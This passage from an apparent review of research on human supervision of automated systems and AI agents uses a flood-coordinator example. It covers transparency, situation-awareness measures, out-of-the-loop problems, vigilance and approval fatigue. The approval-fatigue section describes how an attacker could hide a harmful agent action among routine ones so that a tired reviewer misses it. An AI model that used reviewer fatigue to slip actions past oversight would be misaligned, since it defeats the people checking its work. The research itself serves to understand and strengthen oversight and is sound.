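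AgentGUI can also have another AI model do some of the checking. This model breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's files and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test with 15 required files, one such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the result is little evidence that their contents were correct.

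The amount of information agents produce becomes a problem when they run for longer. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers of agent teams, who struggled to find errors in long conversations between agents. In *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, Kitano and colleagues (2026) ran three research agents in parallel for six weeks. *ParallelPilot*, which cites this work, reports that users could not manage the amount of information and that the researchers responded by sorting the agents' records into categories. Such deployments are valuable because most experiments on oversight rely on artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

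### Transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a component shows its plan, its reasons and its uncertainty. A common guide to what it should show is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and specifies what an agent should show to support each of them. Applied to the supply allocator, the levels might look like this:

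- Level 1, goals and current actions: boat 2 is taking insulin and water to the school shelter.
- Level 2, reasoning: the trip scores 6.4, and a trip to Mill Lane would score 6.0.
- Level 3, expected outcome and uncertainty: the boat arrives at 17:40, nobody reaches Mill Lane before dark, and there is a 60% chance that someone is there.

Level 3 contains the information most likely to make the coordinator reconsider. If the display showed only level 1, the boat's task would look sensible.

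In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model with people who gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle. An agent proposed plans, and the display showed varying amounts of the information behind them. With greater transparency, participants were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones, and their workload did not rise. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) also reports that people and agents performed better together when transparency was greater, both in IMPACT, the control station with play-calling, and in a task with a robot that accompanies infantry.

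Showing uncertainty has had more mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when the interface displayed uncertainty, but the interface seemed less usable. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), more transparency increased trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. This need not be a flaw, since learning about a component's weaknesses shouldn't necessarily make people trust it more.

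A confidence rating alone may be of little use. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later experiment with unmanned vehicles, found that transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but information about its confidence did not. For the flood coordinator, a "60%" beside the Mill Lane sighting may therefore help less than the picture and a note that a tree hides half the roof.

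van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies and found that the effects depended on the person's role. Where people responded to an agent's proposals, three of the four studies that measured it found that transparency improved their decisions, and none found a change in workload. Where people supervised automation and could intervene, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance and to reduce workload. Where they only watched, there was no clear pattern, partly because few of those studies measured performance.

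The review's most useful example for display designers is Skraaning and Jamieson's set of experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, the screens showed the automation's activity beside the equipment involved, along with other visual and spoken information. Operators reported a lower workload and responded faster to disturbances. In a third, an agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators' awareness and workload did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant.

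The third experiment changed both the type of automation and where the information appeared, so it does not show which change mattered. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. If so, the reason for skipping the old town should appear in the old town's row, where the coordinator is already looking, rather than on a separate screen about the route planner.

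This evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and only nine measured situation awareness. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* mentions research in which transparency made people too ready to agree with the automation, a problem similar to the misplaced confidence in the Microsoft study.

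Most of the experiments also involved explanations from a single agent. Four components that each show three levels would give the coordinator 12 sets of information to follow. Under Miller's principle that delegation should determine what gets reported, a component could show only level 1 while it does what the coordinator asked, and all three levels when it does not.

### Strategy games and gaze models

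Designers of real-time strategy games face a similar problem, because a player directs dozens of units that mostly act by themselves. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, proposes these games as a model for AI control rooms. One of his colleagues sometimes runs seven agents in separate text windows, which do not show how far each agent has got or how their work is connected. In a strategy game, the player can survey the whole map, zoom in on a trouble spot, and redirect the units there.

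Adomaitis argues this but reports no test of it. The closest evidence in the drone research is from RoboFlag, where the most flexible interface, which included selecting groups of robots, helped with four robots but not with eight. Games also have a natural map, as the flood does, but coding agents don't, and a picture of an office doesn't show which agent is waiting for another's result.

Software can also try to direct the supervisor's attention. Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, had 24 operators monitor replayed missions in which two drones looked for fires and intruders. Some of the displays showed estimates of each drone's current importance and risk. These cues had no significant effect on awareness or workload, while a virtual-reality headset improved awareness without adding workload. The software generally predicted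 when risk would rise or fall but often missed the peaks, when an operator would most need a warning.

A cue is also wasted if the operator already knows about the problem. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, therefore used a model of people's gaze to estimate what an operator has seen. Their display shows eight values, such as battery level and wind speed, for each of four drones. At each step, a simulated operator looks at one of the 32 values and learns it, while the other values may change unnoticed. The software learns by trial and error which values to highlight so as to keep this total penalty low:

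penalty = sum of (importance × difference between the actual value and the operator's belief) + 500 × number of highlights

A rotor's status has a value of either 0 or 1 and an importance of 100, so an operator who doesn't know that a rotor has failed adds 100 to the penalty at every step. Showing a highlight for one step adds 500, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the time the operator is unaware of the failure by more than five steps.

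In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous wind just as a failed rotor started working again. The software highlighted the rotor and removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at both values, even though the wind was still dangerous. A simple rule that highlights every danger for five seconds might have kept drawing attention to wind the operator already knew about. In other cases, the software failed to highlight something when a highlight would probably have helped.

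No real operators took part, and the simulation assumes that anyone who looks at a value knows it. But people can look at a warning without taking it seriously. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, cited in *ParallelPilot*, 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an AI agent despite an explicit warning, and reported that they had not spent long on the alert.

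## What supervisors know about the situation

A coordinator can read "no footage" beside the old town and still not realise that people there may go unfound tonight, because that takes comprehension and projection as well as perception. Supervising components instead of operating them can make such risks harder to recognise by removing some of the work that keeps a person informed, but it can also help by freeing attention for the whole town.

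### How the role changes awareness

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch automation instead of doing the task may be slower to notice a failure and may not know what to do about it. Boredom, excessive trust and declining skills all contribute, but even an alert and skilled supervisor can lack up-to-date knowledge of the situation.

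One reason is that supervisors process information less actively. To plan a drone's route by hand, the coordinator has to look up the wind, the battery level and the position of the power lines, and will probably remember them for a while. The coordinator can approve a finished route without looking up any of them.

Automation also changes the feedback a person gets. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. One engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot compensated for it, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet fell thousands of feet. A supply allocator could mask a problem in the same way. If one boat's engine is losing power, the allocator may give its trips to other boats, and every delivery will arrive on time until there are no boats to spare.

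The coordinator's knowledge of each component goes out of date while they attend to the others. Suppose the coordinator spends three minutes on the route planner, then two on the image detector, four on the supply allocator and one on the message drafter. By the end of this round, they have not looked at the planner for seven minutes or at the detector for five. If a drone turned back just after the coordinator left the planner, the coordinator instructed the allocator without knowing about it.

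A coordinator who flies one drone by joystick may know one street in detail but not know what is happening in the other districts. In the reconnaissance experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, automatic target recognition improved people's awareness, apparently because it gave them time to look at the rest of the mission.

The benefit depends on what people do with the freed attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who used automation while doing something else had worse awareness than drivers in full control. But a task such as writing an email is unrelated to the road, whereas the flood coordinator's other tasks mostly involve other components. The coordinator may therefore become less aware of one component but more aware of the whole operation. The benefit also depends on whether automation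 actually saves attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm performance if it only makes a person's load more diffuse.

### Two ways to measure awareness

The most common objective test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Roldán and colleagues describe its use for missions with several robots: researchers stop a simulation, blank the screen and ask the operator about the situation, then later compare the answers with what was happening. In the flood, they might test perception by asking where the third drone is, comprehension by asking which district nobody has searched, and projection by asking which district will still be unsearched at 18:00.

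The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) instead asks people to rate the situation and themselves after the task. Three ratings concern their understanding of the situation, four concern the attention they could supply, and three concern the demands the situation made on them. The score is

SART = understanding + supply − demand

Ratings and SAGAT questions can rank the same people in opposite orders. In this invented example, two coordinators rate each item from 1 to 10 and answer six SAGAT questions. One has overlooked the old town, and the other has just discovered the gap.

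| Measure | Has overlooked the old town | Has discovered the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (sum of 3 ratings) | 24 | 18 |
| Supply (sum of 4 ratings) | 24 | 28 |
| Demand (sum of 3 ratings) | 6 | 24 |
| SART score | 42 | 22 |
| Correct SAGAT answers | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The first coordinator feels well informed because nothing seems to be wrong. The second knows more but finds the situation complicated and unstable, which lowers their SART score.

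Two findings cited in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) support this explanation. In a direct comparison, SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART was more closely related to their confidence and their opinion of their own performance. In an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators, ratings of demand and supply were associated with ratings of workload, and only understanding was distinct. A SART score therefore partly measures workload.

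SAGAT also has weaknesses. Freezing a task disrupts it, which makes the method impractical for very short tasks. The method also tests only what the researchers thought to ask, and it relies on memory. An operator who knows where to find a drone's battery level but doesn't remember it will lose a point, even though remembering it may not matter in practice.

### What happens when people take over

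*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reproduces the judgements of human specialists. The level of automation determined how much control they had over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

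Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness and the ability to take over better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Participants had no second task, so competition for their attention cannot explain the loss. A coordinator with four components would also have to divide their attention.

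This result encouraged research on intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kaber note in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that earlier work had mostly assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels, including the five below, that share these functions in different ways. The person and the computer share the monitoring at all of these levels except the first and last.

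| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it | Person's comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Lower |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Lower |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

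Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels with 30 students. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and participants earned points for eliminating them and lost points for each one that reached it. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so participants needed a strategy. Each participant completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation stopped three times and left the participant in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions.

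Participants dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. But they understood the situation better when the computer selected the options, alone or jointly with them. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting options in addition to their other tasks had left participants too little time to take in the situation. Comprehension differed significantly between levels of automation, but perception and projection did not.

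After failures, participants recovered control better if they had been choosing boxes one at a time than if they had been queueing boxes in advance for the computer to process. Those who queued boxes were apparently thinking about future boxes and overlooked what was happening at the time. Automated decision making involved such queues, so takeover was poor in this pair of trials even though comprehension was good in the other. Understanding the situation was evidently not enough for a quick takeover.

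The result for queues is also relevant to plays. A coordinator who calls "Search and reach" for three districts in order may already be planning for the old town when the search of Riverside fails. The game with coloured boxes exaggerates the time pressure, but designers can still guard against this problem by making the current step more prominent on the display than the later ones.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

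Single experiments like these disagree partly because they are small. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch, found that more automation helped people while it worked but made their performance worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. According to NASA training material, performance drops most at the first failure.

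Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment. It then measured how consistently an outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation, using a correlation that runs from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
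| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the most consistent result. The evidence on awareness is weaker, because only five of the 11 experiments found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of low awareness, although people can follow wrong advice for other reasons. Because the method uses rankings, designers cannot use it to estimate how many seconds of delay to expect.

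The trade-off seemed steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Among six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured such performance, so the figure is less reliable than it appears. In the flood, the supply allocator would be riskier than the image detector because it selects actions rather than only analysing information.

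Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether results like these should guide the design of complex workplaces. They then tested the trade-off with professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

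Eight crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew had to deal with a pressure-relief valve that had stuck open. The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well they did so. Crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

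- A valve had failed, not the program that automated the procedures. A program that works may well help a crew to handle a broken valve.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
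- Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show a trade-off between normal operation and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They answered the objection about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The first objection is also weaker than it sounds, because the program could not continue while the valve was stuck, so from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped helping.

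The objection about the awareness test is harder to answer, because SAGAT-style questions about the current state of the plant might have given a different result. In another nuclear experiment, Tao (2021) did find part of the trade-off, reporting that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but lowered their awareness.

The control-room study is a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect as a law, especially for experienced crews. But it is too small and too different from the earlier experiments to show that professionals are immune, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Designers often treat it as settled, as Johnson (2025) does in describing clear trade-offs.

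The skipped district in the flood resembles the stuck valve more than a sudden shutdown, because all the components keep running even though the planner cannot handle the conditions. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns failures that participants could hardly miss, because the automation stopped and left them with the work. A coordinator who must first discover that something is wrong could do worse than those participants, even with the same level of awareness.

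### Losing track of several components

Someone who supervises several components constantly interrupts their own work. When the coordinator leaves the planner to attend to the allocator and then returns, they have to remember what the planner was doing, what they wanted from it and what they had already checked. The developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* had this problem with their agents.

Changes are also easy to miss while a person looks elsewhere. If the coordinator is watching when a drone turns back, its movement on the map attracts attention. A coordinator who looks at the map five minutes later sees only the drone's new position and has to remember the old position to notice the change. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four aircraft, problems that operators had overlooked caused most of the delay.

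Supervisors also seem to be less aware of the situation when they oversee more components. In the simulated wildfire search by Planke and colleagues, awareness ratings fell as the number of drones grew. But participants rated their own awareness while their workload was rising, so the ratings may partly reflect how busy they felt.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment comparing how people monitor ground and aerial vehicles. Eighteen people watched a simulated car or drone travel by itself for about ten seconds. Then a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles approached from different directions. Participants reported how many vehicles approached, from where and in what order, and then filled in SART and a workload questionnaire.

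Participants had four camera views of the scene, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both, depending on the condition. For drones, vibrations on the upper chest or the abdomen also indicated whether the hazard was above or below. The screens were off in the vibration-only condition.

| Measure | Vehicle | Cameras only | Vibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness (SART) | Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
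| Awareness (SART) | Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload | Car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload | Drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights for the drone, compared with eight positions on one plane for the car. Vibration improved awareness scores with or without the cameras. It did not significantly change workload, but the study had little power to detect a small increase.

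SART combines ratings of demand, understanding and supplied attention, which affects what these scores mean. With cameras only, the drone's score was 5.3 points below the car's. Higher demand ratings lowered it by 5.6 points and lower understanding ratings by 2.1, while higher ratings of supplied attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the difference therefore repeats the workload questionnaire's finding that people found the drone more demanding.

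The same applies to the vest. For the drone, vibration alone scored 5.5 points higher than cameras alone, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand. With the screens off, participants had less to look at. On understanding alone, only the combination of cameras and vibration scored significantly better than cameras alone. The published outcomes do not include how accurately participants reported the hazards, so it is unclear whether those who felt more aware also knew more.

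Each trial also involved only one supervised vehicle. The study suggests that a coordinator may find drones harder to follow than boats, and that a vibration could alert them to a problem while they are looking at another part of the display. It doesn't test what happens when someone has to follow a drone and a boat at once, or when several components send vibrations for different reasons.

### Is directing better than watching?

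Some designers expect that a person who sets goals and priorities will stay better informed than one who only watches, because directing requires active thought. The coordinator has to find out who needs insulin and how certain the sightings are before ranking medicine against rescue, but someone watching the allocator make that choice can skip those questions.

Endsley and Kiris provide the most direct support, since people who kept more control over decisions lost less awareness. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, as takeover performance fell most when automation also selected the actions. In both cases, though, the people who did better were making individual decisions. A coordinator who sets weights once for the allocator to apply to 50 trips is not choosing those trips, and may know as little about them as someone who only watches.

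Kaber and Endsley's results are a more serious problem for the claim. In batch processing, participants devised and selected the strategy and the computer carried it out, much as a supervisor directs components. Their comprehension was lower than under supervisory control or full automation, where the computer did the planning, because directing the work took time they needed to follow it. The game required a constant stream of decisions, whereas a flood coordinator may set priorities only a few times an hour. The loss of comprehension could therefore be much smaller for the coordinator.

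None of these experiments compares directing several AI components through goals with watching the same components do the same work. The RoboFlag experiments compared different kinds of command, and participants in the wildfire search chose their own method.

A yoked experiment could test the claim. One coordinator would direct the four components through a simulated flood, while a partner watched an identical run without giving instructions. The simulation would freeze for both at the same moments, and both would answer questions about what each component was doing and which districts nobody had searched. If directing improves people's knowledge only of the parts they have given instructions about, the coordinator will know more than the partner about the boats but be just as likely to overlook the old town.

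## Boredom, overload and engagement

A coordinator can follow a situation only while paying attention to it, and can go from bored to overloaded within a few hours. On a quiet night after the flood's peak, the four components may need a decision only every half hour. When the rain returns at dawn, they may send more requests than anyone can read.

### What engagement means

People use "engagement" for several things that don't always go together.

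| Aspect | Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | Staying focused on a task over time | Rare signals noticed or missed, video of where the person looks, eye tracking |
| Effort | How hard the person works mentally | Workload questionnaires, time spent, heart rate |
| Interest | Whether the task holds the person's curiosity | Ratings of interest and boredom |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of causing what happens | Ratings of control, estimates of the time between an action and its effect |

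The time estimates are an indirect measure. When people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than if something else had moved their finger. Psychologists call this intentional binding, though they disagree about how much of it reflects agency.

A coordinator could score well on all four aspects and still overlook the old town. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the error).

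### Too little to do

The half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge cited reflects the vigilance decrement, which is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step.

Drone operators spend most of their shifts, which can last 12 hours, watching and waiting, according to MIT News. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, recreated these conditions in a four-hour simulation. Software scheduled several vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the participant's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The quietest condition required about eight inputs in the whole session. The researchers filmed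 participants to see when they turned away from the screen.

Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and they found it harder to stay focused on the task as the hours passed. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He returned to the screen periodically and paid just enough attention to help the automation when necessary. Most of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

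Distraction therefore did less harm than one might expect, at least for people who looked back often enough. But there were too few top performers to show that looking back often caused their good scores. Looking back also works only if problems can wait until the next look. In 2009 the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis.

### Too steady to check

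Busy people also miss failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

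After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Complacency thus occurred only when other work competed for attention and the automation's performance did not change.

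Someone who supervises several components will normally have some that behave consistently and other tasks that compete for attention. If the image detector has behaved the same way for hours and the supply allocator is sending queries that need urgent answers, the coordinator will probably stop checking the detector. Extra tasks might relieve boredom on a quiet night, but they could also make this complacency more likely.

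The experiment is weaker evidence of complacency, which means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. Someone who checks often enough will still miss some failures.

### Waits that are too short to use

An AI agent often works for a few minutes at a time. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about these waits. Users could not predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Many found the agent's record of its work hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media, which sometimes held their attention longer than they intended.

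Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It points out decisions the agent has made without asking the user and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people worked on tasks with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly from thinking more about the problem, which they welcomed, and partly from working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work.

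Developers also fill the wait by starting more agents. Those interviewed for *ParallelPilot* consistently gave idle time as a reason for running several sessions, and estimated that parallel sessions made up 45% of their coding. One used to have nothing to do while a program compiled but, with five or six agents running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

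### Too much to do

Agents can produce text much faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an average adult reader. Three agents writing at once would produce roughly 20 to 25 times as much as their supervisor could read.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes engineers who evaluate an AI suggestion, ask for a better one and evaluate again, with each round adding mental fatigue and another context switch. Some of its evidence comes from blogs and press articles.

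The clearest measurements of switching show a smaller change. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found from activity logs that developers who used AI tools increased their context switches by about 6.4 per month, while non-users reduced theirs by about 7.6. In the accompanying survey, 53% noticed no change, 26% reported more switching and 21% reported less. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they may understate the switching involved in running several agents at once.

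### Approval fatigue

When software keeps asking for permission, people may start granting it without much thought, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what approval fatigue could do to safety. In the model, software gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, then either lets it run or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer starts out perfectly reliable but tires after a certain number of reviews, C. The probability of catching a dangerous action at review number n is

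r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many that are hard to judge.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
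|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, safety improves as the reviewer sees more actions, then declines as fatigue outweighs the benefit. No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the modelled reviewer never recovers, even after a break. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how people's acceptance rates change as they tire, which could help replace the assumed curve with a measured one.

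The inverted U also requires software that can distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. Suppose the flood coordinator receives 60 requests, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and C is 25. A coordinator who reviews all 60 catches 7.9 of the dangerous ones on average. If the software filters out 35 harmless requests, the coordinator catches all 10. But if it filters out 35 at random, about 4.2 dangerous requests reach the coordinator, and the rest go ahead without review.

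To catch every dangerous action, Turan's software had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer too. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In a simulation with C set to 25 and 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, but never when it sent 26%. The lower review rate stopped protecting against the attack at around 100 routine actions. A storm could have the same effect without an attacker, if a mistaken evacuation order appeared among dozens of ordinary updates.

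### The "brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 workers at large US companies for the consulting firm BCG. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), they asked workers whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

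Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, also reports that AI work requiring a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, was associated in the survey with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

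These results fit the idea that checking AI output is tiring, but they do not show how many components a person can supervise. A person may use four tools one after another or run ten agents through a single tool, so the number of tools does not measure how many components they supervise at once. People who use four tools may also have more demanding jobs. The question asked respondents to judge both whether they were fatigued and whether AI had caused it, and a "yes" could refer to a single afternoon or to every working day.

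### Active but not evaluating

Constant clicking, testing and asking questions can make a coordinator look engaged, and Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether such activity helps people catch errors. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two, it contained an error that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

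One program calculated what a member owed but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants handled tasks with such hidden errors 71 times.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
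| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more errors in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. In the largest group of failures, participants checked the work only in a generic way, for example by asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, the evidence of the error was on the screen, but the participant did not understand it.

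Participants often felt confident despite leaving the hidden error in place, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those tasks. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

Typing was also a poor sign of scrutiny. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the hidden error, compared with 43% when they did not. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. An interface that treats pauses in typing as inattention could therefore interrupt a coordinator who is about to find a mistake.

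Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people experienced that second sequence, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Across all participants, the share of hidden errors fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. Their checks were better targeted in the later tasks, although they were no more likely to do extra ones.

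Short programming exercises with planted errors differ from real work, and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task. But interviews with 17 experienced developers, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, suggest that people rely on similar shortcuts in their jobs. The developers put effort into setting limits for agents, planning with them and reviewing finished work, but rarely watched them work. When reviewing, they used four shortcuts:

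- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, summaries and explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

The hidden errors in *Looks Fine to Me* looked harmless because the tests passed. The last shortcut is also risky for a flood coordinator, who cannot be an expert in everything the components do. One developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more if they agreed.

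The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. But one developer read and approved every line so they could explain the code to colleagues. Most of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and they mainly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them.

### Are strategic roles more engaging?

Setting goals and priorities seems more interesting than watching a screen, and some evidence supports this. The 17 developers readily put effort into planning but little into live monitoring. However, some planned carefully to have less to review later, so their effort doesn't prove they enjoyed planning. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked AI output more closely when a task interested them or the stakes were high, which suggests that a coordinator who cares about the priorities may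 also examine the results more carefully.

In the survey by Bedard and colleagues, about 9% of managers and leaders reported "brain fry", compared with 18% of people in software development and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro. Managers may find directing AI less tiring because they are used to delegating, but the survey is only weak evidence for this, since they may simply do less of the reading and checking themselves.

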